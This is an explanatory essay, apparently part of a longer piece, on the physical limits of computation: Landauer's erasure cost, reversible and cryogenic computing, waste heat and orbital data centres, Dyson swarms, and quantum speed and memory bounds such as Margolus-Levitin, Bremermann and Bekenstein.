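| Bits erased per 16-bit FLOP | Least energy per FLOP at 300 K (joules) | H100's energy use as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 250 million |
| 16 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 15 million |
| 480 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 510,000 |
| 4,800 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 51,000 |
| 48,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5,100 |

A gap of about 50,000 seems a reasonable central estimate, but it could easily be ten times larger or smaller. The H100 came out in 2022, and newer chips are more efficient. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, the rate given earlier, four years of progress would narrow the gap by a factor of 3.8. That is less than the uncertainty about how many bits a FLOP erases.

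Much of the energy goes into moving data. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit FLOP takes about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules) in the arithmetic circuits. Sending one bit across the chip takes 600 femtojoules, and fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5,000. Moving a bit does not erase it, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for moving data. Ordinary chips use this energy because they charge a wire for each signal and then discard the charge.

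### The nearer limit of ordinary transistors

Almost all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS, whose practical minimum energy per switch is well above Landauer's limit. A transistor that stored a bit behind an energy barrier of only kT ln 2 would be useless, because random thermal motion would carry the bit over the barrier at about half of its chances to cross. The probability of crossing falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so its transistors together have about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances to fail every second. With a barrier of 50 kT, this simple formula gives an error somewhere on the chip about every 35 seconds. Ordinary CMOS turns most of the stored energy into heat at each switch, so every switch takes enough energy for the whole barrier.

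Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI, estimated how efficient CMOS could become. They put the energy per switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 10 to 350 times kT ln 2. (They give kT ln 2 at 300 K as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is really the value of kT. The slip is small compared with the width of their range.)

They then added the energy for charging the wires, which depends on their length and the square of the voltage. Lower voltages would save energy, but a transistor working at a very low voltage no longer switches off properly. They allowed for 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 in current chips. The current that leaks through idle transistors turned out too small to matter.

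Random draws from all these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers. That is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation in the results is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If a 16-bit FLOP erases 4,800 bits, a CMOS processor at the central estimate would still use about 250 times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit.

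Energy efficiency gains in computing have already slowed somewhat. Ho and colleagues cite Jonathan Koomey's finding that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

Electricity was a minor part of the cost of computing when Ho and colleagues wrote. An H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years of operation. If chips were free and electricity cost $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy at most about 5 × 10²¹ 16-bit FLOP under their central estimate.

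### Computing without erasing

The main reply to Landauer's argument is that a computer need not erase anything. A reversible computer uses only operations whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. An ordinary XOR gate turns two bits, a and b, into one bit that shows whether they differ. The reversible version also keeps a, and applying it again restores b.

Keeping every input would soon fill the memory with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to clear them without erasing them. The computer works out the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards until everything except the copy is back in its starting state. This takes about twice as many steps, and the intermediate results still take up memory until the backward run clears them.

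The hardware must also avoid wasting energy. If a circuit with resistance R connects a wire with capacitance C to a voltage V all at once, ½CV² is lost as heat. If the voltage rises slowly over a time τ, the heat is only about (RC/τ)CV², and the circuit can later recover most of the energy stored on the wire. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites an experiment in which moving charge through a resistor released much less than kT ln 2 of heat, provided that no information was lost.

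Each step of a reversible machine releases heat in inverse proportion to the time it takes, so running twice as fast doubles the heat per step and quadruples the power. A designer with a fixed power supply can therefore get more computing done by adding devices and running them all more slowly. If N devices share a power P, their combined speed grows as the square root of N × P, so four times as many devices on the same power can do twice as much computing.

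Running ever more slowly does not bring the cost down to zero, because errors build up while the machine waits. Correcting an error means erasing the record of what went wrong, and that erasure costs at least kT ln 2. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that if errors occur at a constant rate, there is a best speed. Let a/τ be the frictional heat of a step lasting τ, and let r be the rate of errors in each device. The heat per step is then at least

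a/τ + rτkT ln 2,

which has a minimum of 2√(a·r·kT ln 2).

Suppose that a step lasting one nanosecond releases kT ln 2 through friction, and that each device makes one error a second. These are illustrative figures for a machine far better than any that exists. Steps would use the least energy, about 1/16,000 of kT ln 2 each, if they took about 32 microseconds. One watt could then power 5.5 × 10²⁴ steps a second. But running that many steps at this speed would take 1.7 × 10²⁰ devices working at once. If each device were a single transistor, that would equal the number of transistors in two billion H100s. The cost of hardware would lead any real designer to use fewer devices, run them faster and accept a smaller energy saving.

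Real hardware is at a much earlier stage. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the engineer Michael Frank worked on test systems at MIT in the 1990s that demonstrated reversible logic. The British company Vaire Computing has since built Ice River, a chip with its own energy-recycling power supply.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a set of capacitors on the chip and 1.41 for an adder circuit, at 500 million cycles a second. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy this one used, the adder saved 29%, which is consistent with the saving of around 30% given in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*.

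Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Vaire claims its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, and noted that nobody had independently verified the results. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the logic on the first chip was deliberately simple and unoptimised, and that the second chip would focus on logic. FirstPrinciples says that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones.

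If a FLOP erases 4,800 bits, a chip 4,000 times as energy-efficient as the H100 would still use about 13 times the Landauer limit. Reversible techniques could therefore be useful for a long time before they got below the limit, by recovering energy that ordinary chips waste. A 30% energy saving on an adder is little evidence of whether they will ever get below it.

### Cooling the computer

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase bits with less energy. At 4.2 K, the temperature of liquid helium, the limit is 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules, or 1/71 of its value at 300 K.

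The work needed for refrigeration cancels the energy saved by running a computer cold. An ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 K into a room at 300 K. Both the work and the original joule end up as heat in the room, so each erasure still uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the room. Real refrigerators need more. Bennett and colleagues note that cooling a machine down does not in itself waste energy, since an ideal engine could recover the work as the machine warmed up again. However, the refrigerator must keep doing work to remove the heat from new erasures.

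*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) describes a memory that works at 4.2 K. A team led by Yonathan Anahory at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem stored a bit in the position of a tiny whirlpool of current in a niobium film. JNS's *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* quotes Anahory's estimate that the bit can run at about five times the Landauer limit. At 4.2 K, that would be 2 × 10⁻²² joules, well below the limit at room temperature. But the total rises to about five times the room-temperature limit when the energy used by an ideal refrigerator is included.

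The estimate is also indirect. The team measured a bit as they rocked it continuously back and forth, and used simulations to work out how much energy a true erasure would use. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* reports that one of the three referees opposed publication, arguing that the team had inferred the work rather than measured it.

Cooling a computer saves energy overall only where the surroundings are already cold. The background radiation in space has a temperature of about 2.7 K, so a computer that could release all its heat at that temperature would have a Landauer limit about 110 times lower than one on Earth.

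Space is also getting colder as the universe expands. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggest that advanced civilisations might store their energy and lie dormant until space is colder. They calculate that waiting could let a civilisation do 10³⁰ times as much computation. This factor comes from the background temperature, which according to Bennett and colleagues will settle at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K after roughly a trillion years, 10³⁰ times colder than today.

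Bennett and colleagues think the calculation tacitly assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending it into the background radiation. Erasure uses up the gap between a system's actual entropy and the most it could have. Anything that has not yet reached equilibrium has such a gap, and can take in one bit of entropy for each bit the computer erases. For example, a heat engine running between two objects at different temperatures can power the erasures and put the entropy into the colder object until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits this can erase depends only on the two objects, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

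Waiting would help only after a civilisation had used up every such difference in all the matter it could reach. Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, it could keep erasing bits by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using it as a new place to put entropy. They admit that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe. But their objection seems to me to rule out the factor of 10³⁰ as a reason to wait now, because the universe is still full of stars and planets far from equilibrium.

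Waiting increases the total number of operations a civilisation can perform over all time. Computing power is the number of operations per second, which is zero while the civilisation is dormant.

### What a fixed power supply buys

At the Landauer limit, one watt can erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second at 300 K. The world's AI chips need roughly 10 gigawatts, which would be enough for 3.5 × 10³⁰ erasures a second at that limit. At 4,800 erasures per FLOP, that is 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP per second, compared with about 1.5 × 10²² for 15 million H100s. Past that point, a machine that erases bits at room temperature would need ten times the power to become ten times faster, so infinite computing power would require infinite electrical power.

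Reversible computing allows more steps for the same energy, but friction and errors still make each step use a minimum amount of energy, so a finite power supply can run only a finite number of steps. The Margolus-Levitin theorem, a quantum limit on how fast a system can change its state, also applies to reversible machines.

The effect of a higher ceiling depends on how computing power grows. The illustrative reversible machine would raise the ceiling 16,000-fold, enough for 14 more doublings. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take 28 years to grow that much. If it instead followed the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), with t in years, it would climb from 1,000 to 16 million in less than four days.

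## Power supply and waste heat

Once efficiency stops improving, faster computing needs more power, and all the added power has to be removed from the machine. In *Orbital Data Centers*, an assessment of computing in space, Turyshev (2026) notes that nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Even when a satellite sends its results to Earth by laser, the light carries away a negligible share of that energy. The 700 watts an H100 GPU draws would bring a litre of tap water to the boil in about eight minutes.

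A computer in steady operation must shed heat as fast as it draws electrical power, and it can do so only through its surface. Its power is therefore limited both by the supply and by how much heat its surface can shed before the chips get too hot. Engineers already face the second limit in a single server rack. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and projects another fourfold rise by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator would then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

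### A ladder of power supplies

The table lists the power people use now and the power available from the Sun. The last column shows how many bits per second each supply could erase at 300 K if every erasure used only the Landauer minimum.

| Supply | Average power (watts) | Multiple of the row above | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | – | 1.9 × 10³¹ |
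| World electricity, 2025 | 3.7 × 10¹² | 67 | 1.3 × 10³³ |
| World energy use, all sources, 2022 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 5.6 | 7.1 × 10³³ |
| Sunlight absorbed by the Earth | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5,900 | 4.2 × 10³⁷ |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 billion | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |

The first row uses the International Energy Agency's (IEA) estimate that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 55 gigawatts on average. The second row is calculated from the IEA's estimate that this was 1.5% of the world's electricity. The third row uses the 180,000 terawatt-hours given in *Waste Heat and Habitability* by Balbi and Lingam (2024).

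Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. The average over the whole globe, including the night side, is 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over its surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The Sun's whole output equals 1,360 watts per square metre multiplied by the area of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit.

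Data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, while the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the growth of world electricity demand at 3%. Data centres can grow faster than the electricity supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, but a 67-fold increase over the 2025 level would leave nothing for anyone else. The IEA's central projection for 2030 is 950 terawatt-hours, about 3% of the world total.

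The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, through better software as well as better chips. Total energy use still rose, because more people used AI and gave it more demanding tasks.

The present difficulty is adding power fast enough. Turyshev cites projections that data centres in the United States, which used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028. To meet this demand, utilities would have to add 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average supply every year and deliver it where the data centres are. Developers who don't want to wait for a grid connection can build their own gas-fired plants, but the IEA finds that a reliable plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the load it serves, and gas turbines are scarce.

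Power stations can take much longer to build than data centres. Rick Ward, founder of the space-computing company OrbitsEdge, says in Saxena's *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (2026) that a data centre takes about two years to build. Two recent nuclear reactors in Georgia took 15 years. If a feedback loop needs new power stations, each cycle includes the time it takes to build them.

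### How much heat the Earth can shed

The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a perfect radiator at temperature T emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre, which a perfect radiator would emit at 255 K, or −18 °C. The ground is warmer, averaging about 288 K, because the atmosphere absorbs much of the outgoing radiation and sends part of it back down.

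If nuclear or fossil-fuelled power stations released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the Earth would have to radiate 1% more. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the Earth's radiating temperature would rise by only about 0.25%, or 0.6 K. This excludes climate feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in warmer air.

That 1% is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times all the energy people use and 22,000 times the electricity data centres use. Spread over the Earth's surface, it is 2.4 watts per square metre, a little less than the 2.7 watts that Balbi and Lingam cite for the warming effect of human greenhouse gas emissions so far. Waste heat now contributes 0.04 watts per square metre.

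Balbi and Lingam apply the same balance to the ground. If F is the sunlight absorbed per square metre, Q the added heat and T₀ the original temperature, the warming is

ΔT = T₀[(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1].

The table applies their formula to four amounts of heat, with T₀ at 288 K.

| Added heat (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming at the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10¹³ (present energy use) | 0.017% | 0.01 K |
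| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1% | 0.7 K |
| 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 8.6% | 6 K |
| 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 72% | 42 K |

They chose the last two levels of warming as thresholds. In one set of ecological models, rapid warming of about 6 K was enough to make global biodiversity collapse. With 42 K of warming, the Earth would approach a moist greenhouse, a state in which a planet can lose much of its water.

The formula probably underestimates the warming because it holds the atmosphere fixed, but it is accurate enough for an argument about orders of magnitude. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to the heat that the United States and western Europe might release in 2100, it gave 0.36 K, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 K in detailed climate simulations.

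The physicist Thomas Murphy published a better-known version of the argument in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). He starts from a world energy use of 18 terawatts and lets it grow tenfold every century, close to its historical rate. He calculates the Earth's radiating temperature from the Stefan-Boltzmann law and adds a fixed 33 K for the greenhouse effect. In this calculation, the surface reaches the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Balbi and Lingam also assume steady growth and find that even at 1% a year, a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within 1,000 years.

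Murphy uses this scenario to show that extrapolating past growth leads to absurd results, and says it isn't a prediction. He thinks energy growth will stop much sooner for other reasons, and it has already slowed over the past 50 years. The power at which the planet would overheat is much more certain than the date. At the boiling point in Murphy's scenario, waste heat would be about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ watts. Balbi and Lingam's formula, which treats the greenhouse effect differently, gives 2.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

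Both calculations treat energy use as extra heat. This is right for nuclear and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels on the ground mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel would add 0.3 joules of heat for each joule it supplied, if it replaced a surface that reflected 30% of the light.

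Real panels have less of an advantage. A black panel with 20% efficiency turns 20 of every 100 joules of sunlight into electricity and absorbs 30 that the surface it covers would have reflected, so it adds 1.5 joules of heat per joule of electricity. A fuel-burning power station with 40% efficiency adds 2.5 joules. Perfect black panels over the whole Earth would collect 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, but according to the formula they would also warm the surface by about 27 K.

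Economists have long disputed what physical limits mean for growth. According to *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, one side argues that finite resources constrain growth, and the other that higher productivity and substitution can relax the constraint. In the model of *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run*, growth continues indefinitely only if people address the waste heat. For machines that erase bits, higher productivity can make up for a cap on power only until they reach the Landauer limit.

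### What moving into orbit changes

A computer in orbit can send its waste heat directly into space, which almost entirely removes the planetary heat limit. It can also have nearly continuous sunlight and needs no grid connection. Several companies plan to build data centres in orbit because they are short of power and building sites on Earth. Saxena reports that voters in ten US states backed restrictions on data centres in November 2026. The plans are not meant to prevent the planet from overheating, as data centres now add less than a millionth of the heat that the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

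Cooling is harder in orbit because a satellite can only radiate its heat away, while on the ground air or water can carry it off. A perfect one-sided radiator at 300 K sheds about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 2.2 square kilometres of radiator. Radiating from both sides would halve this area. Raising the radiator's temperature to 350 K would reduce it by 46%.

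The radiator must be cooler than the chips, because heat flows only from hotter to colder parts. If the radiator is at 350 K (77 °C), the chips must be hotter still, but Turyshev points out that high-performance processors generally have to run well below the temperature that would destroy them. Real radiators also emit less heat than perfect ones, and they absorb some from the Sun and the Earth. In Turyshev's base case, one megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square metres of radiator.

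Other estimates are broadly similar. Saxena quotes 13,000 square feet (about 1,200 square metres) per megawatt, which is about the area a perfect one-sided radiator would need at 75 °C. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes small computing nodes that each shed about two kilowatts through a two-by-three-metre panel, with the electronics at about 80 °C. At that rate, a megawatt would need 3,000 square metres.

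The solar panels would be larger than the radiators. Supplying Turyshev's megawatt would take 5,640 square metres of panels, because solar cells convert only a fraction of the sunlight and wear out. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a single sheet with chips between a layer of solar cells and a radiator. Each square metre supplies up to 370 watts, and the heat leaves over the same area that collected the light. A black sheet that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 331 K (58 °C) whether or not the chips are running, because all the absorbed sunlight becomes heat either way.

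The proposed orbital data centres are far larger than anything that has flown. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate a million data-centre satellites and specified 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity per year. Blue Origin applied for 51,600 satellites. Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026) reports that the US government authorised SpaceX's plan in late November. Days later, Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX, according to Jewett's *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (2026).

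Google launched a satellite in October 2026 for a first test of its own AI chips in orbit, but Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers into orbit* (2026) reports that the satellite can run for only 15 minutes at a time. Google's next satellites will each have roughly the capacity of one data-centre rack, with the first launch planned for early 2029. A test on this scale provides little evidence about whether anyone can remove a gigawatt of waste heat in space.

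Mass and cost are the larger obstacles. Turyshev puts the solar panels, batteries and radiators at 29 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, and the complete satellite at 34 to 59. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital data centre could match the cost of one on the ground only if building and launching the satellites cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 launch is 3.4 to 13.5 times that, not including the satellite. Turyshev thinks orbital computing could make sense early on for processing data collected in space, because not all of the data would have to be sent to the ground.

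At the same 40 kilograms per kilowatt, SpaceX's 100 gigawatts a year would mean launching four million tonnes of hardware every year, including about 560 square kilometres of solar panels and 250 of radiators. Lighter designs would help. The Vanguard USA's *Cowboy Space unveils Big Iron orbital AI data center rocket* (2026) reports that the start-up Cowboy Space plans a one-megawatt satellite measuring 132 metres by 73. Its area would be about 9,600 square metres, compared with about 8,100 for Turyshev's panels and radiators at the same power. But Cowboy's rocket is designed to carry just over 15 tonnes to that orbit, and Turyshev's panels, batteries and radiators alone would weigh 29, so the company will have to roughly halve their weight. It does not expect to fly the rocket before 2028.

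SpaceX would need 37 years to match the world's present electricity supply if it kept up its planned pace and nothing wore out. Orbit has room for panels that generate many orders of magnitude more power, but they would still have to be built and launched.

### A swarm around the Sun

The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. To use the rest, a civilisation would have to surround the Sun with collectors. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that astronomers look for such structures, now called Dyson spheres, around other stars. A solid shell would be unstable, so the usual version is a swarm of separate satellites. The satellites could not store a star's output for long without destroying themselves, so they would have to radiate it all as heat.

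Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculates how much computing a swarm could do at the Landauer limit. He treats it as a thin layer at a distance R from the star, absorbing all the light on one side and radiating heat outwards from the other. If the star has radius R* and surface temperature T*, the radiators settle at

T = T*√(R*/R).

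With L as the star's total output in watts, the number of bits the swarm can erase per second is then

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*).

The last factor is the largest share of the starlight's energy that any engine could turn into useful work. The 4/3 is there because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing into surroundings at the same temperature.

*Dyson Spheres* (2020) explains that a colder swarm can extract more work from the starlight and needs less energy for each erasure. But a colder radiator emits less per square metre, so the swarm has to be larger. The table applies Wright's formulas to the Sun, with distances in astronomical units (1 au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

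| Distance (au) | Radiator temperature | Area, compared with 1 au | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,245 K | 1/100 | 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 1 | 394 K | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 10 | 124 K | 100 | 4.2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 100 | 39 K | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ |

Moving from 1 au to 100 au requires 10,000 times the area but yields only about ten times the computing. If mass grows in proportion to area, doubling the mass increases computing by only about 20%. Builders with little material would therefore do best to place it as close to the star as the machinery can tolerate. A square metre at 0.1 au does about 27 times as much computing as one at 1 au, because the stronger light more than makes up for the extra energy each erasure needs at a higher temperature.

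Material would be scarce for a long time. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at 1 au would need about as much matter as the Earth contains. People have put roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit. A swarm would also waste some of its area, because satellites on random orbits block one another's light. If their total collecting area equalled the full sphere's, they would catch about 63% of the sunlight, and with twice that area about 86%.

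The computer scientist Robert Bradbury imagined nested shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it, and called the result a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. Wright shows that the inner shells add nothing if the computers work at the Landauer limit. The total number of erasures depends on how much the entropy of the light increases between the star's surface and the outermost radiators, so each erasure in an inner shell leaves one fewer for the shells outside it.

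Nesting shells around a star could help less efficient computers. A machine far above the Landauer limit needs about the same energy per operation at any temperature, so the number of operations it can perform depends on how much work the starlight can do on its way out. Wright calculates that five ideal shells, at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output, because the same energy does useful work in each shell. Present-day chips could not survive in the hottest shell.

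Even an unlimited supply of matter would not make the rate of bit erasure infinite. Radiators cannot be colder than the 2.7 K background radiation of space. At that temperature, the Sun's output could power at most 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ erasures per second, about 100 times the figure for a swarm at 1 au. To erase bits faster, a civilisation would need a power source besides the Sun, such as another star.

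## How fast and how densely matter can compute

A computer that erased nothing would escape the Landauer limit in principle, but its energy would still limit its speed. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any physical change, and systems with more energy can change faster. The machine must have this energy during the change but doesn't have to use it up.

### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

Each step of an ordinary computation leaves the machine in a detectably different state. Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the time a system takes to reach an orthogonal state is at least

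t = h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have.

A changing quantum state is a combination of states with different energies, each of which oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The combination becomes orthogonal to its starting state when the components have drifted far enough out of step to cancel. The fastest case has two equal components, one with zero energy and one with energy 2E. The second completes half an oscillation in time h/4E, which makes the state orthogonal to the original.

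The proof that nothing is faster takes a few lines. Let pₙ be the probability of finding the system with energy Eₙ, and let ħ be h/2π. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is S = Σ pₙe^(−iEₙt/ħ), which is zero when the two are orthogonal. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the energies gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

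If S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had published a similar limit in 1945 that used the spread of the energies instead of their average. Deffner and Campbell (2017) explain in *Quantum speed limits* that the spread can be infinite even when the average is finite. The older limit therefore allowed unlimited speed on a finite amount of energy, which the Margolus-Levitin theorem rules out.

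Real machines fall a little short of the limit. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), any system warmer than absolute zero has some chance of being in each of its possible states, and a system like that can never reach the limit exactly.

The time h/4E applies to a system that switches back and forth between two states. For a long sequence of different states, Margolus and Levitin found a minimum of h/2E per step, so a system with one joule of energy can take at most about 3 × 10³³ steps per second. Quantum computers can solve some problems in fewer steps than ordinary computers, but the theorem also limits how fast they can change state.

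### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, used the theorem in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) to work out the greatest possible speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram. He assumed that all of its mass was available as energy:

E = mc² = 1 × (2.9979 × 10⁸)² = 8.9874 × 10¹⁶ joules.

If each operation takes at least h/4E, which is the same as πħ/2E, the number of operations per second is at most

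2E/(πħ) = (2 × 8.9874 × 10¹⁶)/(3.1416 × 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰.

Dividing the work among more parts does not raise this total. If N logic gates share the energy equally, each gets 1/N of the energy and runs N times more slowly than a single gate with all of it. Operations that cycle through many states take twice as long, which halves the limit to 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The limit is low enough to rule out some forecasts. An average atom in the Earth has a mass of about 4.5 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so it can perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations per second. If the world's computing power doubled every six months for a century, as in the earlier example, every atom in the Earth would have to perform about 10³² FLOP per second, more than four million times this limit.

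### Bremermann's limit

The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a limit of almost the same size decades earlier. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass.

He supposed that a computer represents each bit by an amount of energy ΔE, which it must measure to read the bit. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, ΔE × Δt ≥ h, to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least a time Δt. A machine with total energy mc² could then read at most mc²/h bits per second. This limit is 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram, which he rounded up.

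The uncertainty relation describes how long a system takes to change by itself, as in Mandelstam and Tamm's work. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown in 1961 that it sets no minimum time for measuring an energy. Lloyd lists Bremermann's misreading of the relation among several criticisms of his argument.

Even so, Lloyd's figure is only four times mc²/h. Bremermann's figure was close to Lloyd's because mc²/h is the only combination of mass, the speed of light and Planck's constant that gives a rate. Any limit that depends only on these three quantities must be a multiple of mc²/h, even if the argument for the limit is wrong.

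Bremermann wanted to show that faster computers would not solve the search problems that then held up research on pattern recognition and theorem proving. A mosaic of 100 by 100 black or white cells, for example, has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, but he calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits.

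### How many bits fit into a region

A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Its maximum entropy is S = k ln W, so the number of bits is S/(k ln 2). Lloyd estimated the largest memory for one kilogram in one litre by looking for the form of its energy with the most states, which he approximated as a box full of radiation. The radiation would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ K and an entropy of 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. Including 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold.

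The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit, which applies whatever the contents of the region. According to the Bekenstein bound, a region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits.

A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres. If it contains one kilogram, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, about 75 billion times the memory of Lloyd's radiation.

The Bekenstein bound rises with the energy inside a region, so on its own it would allow unlimited memory in a litre. Gravity limits that energy, because a sphere of radius R collapses into a black hole if it contains more than c⁴R/2G of energy, where G is the gravitational constant. Substituting this energy into the bound gives πc³R²/(ħG ln 2) bits, so the most information a region can hold is proportional to its surface area, at about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre.

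Gravity limits speed in the same way. *Physical limits on information processing* (Hsu, 2006) combines the energy requirement for processing information with general relativity's limit on energy density. A one-litre sphere can contain at most 4.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms, about seven times the mass of the Earth. At Lloyd's rate per kilogram, that mass could perform 2.3 × 10⁷⁶ operations per second on up to 6.7 × 10⁶⁷ bits. At that mass, the sphere would be a black hole, and adding more would make it grow beyond a litre.

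Compressing a fixed mass has different effects, as the table shows for one kilogram. The figures come from Lloyd's calculations.

| Form of the kilogram | Bits | Operations per second | Operations per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Radiation filling one litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ |

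Squeezing the radiation into a black hole would leave the total speed unchanged but reduce the memory to about 4,800 terabytes, so each bit could change far more often. Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute. It could do so only if the radiation it gives off carries processed information out. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

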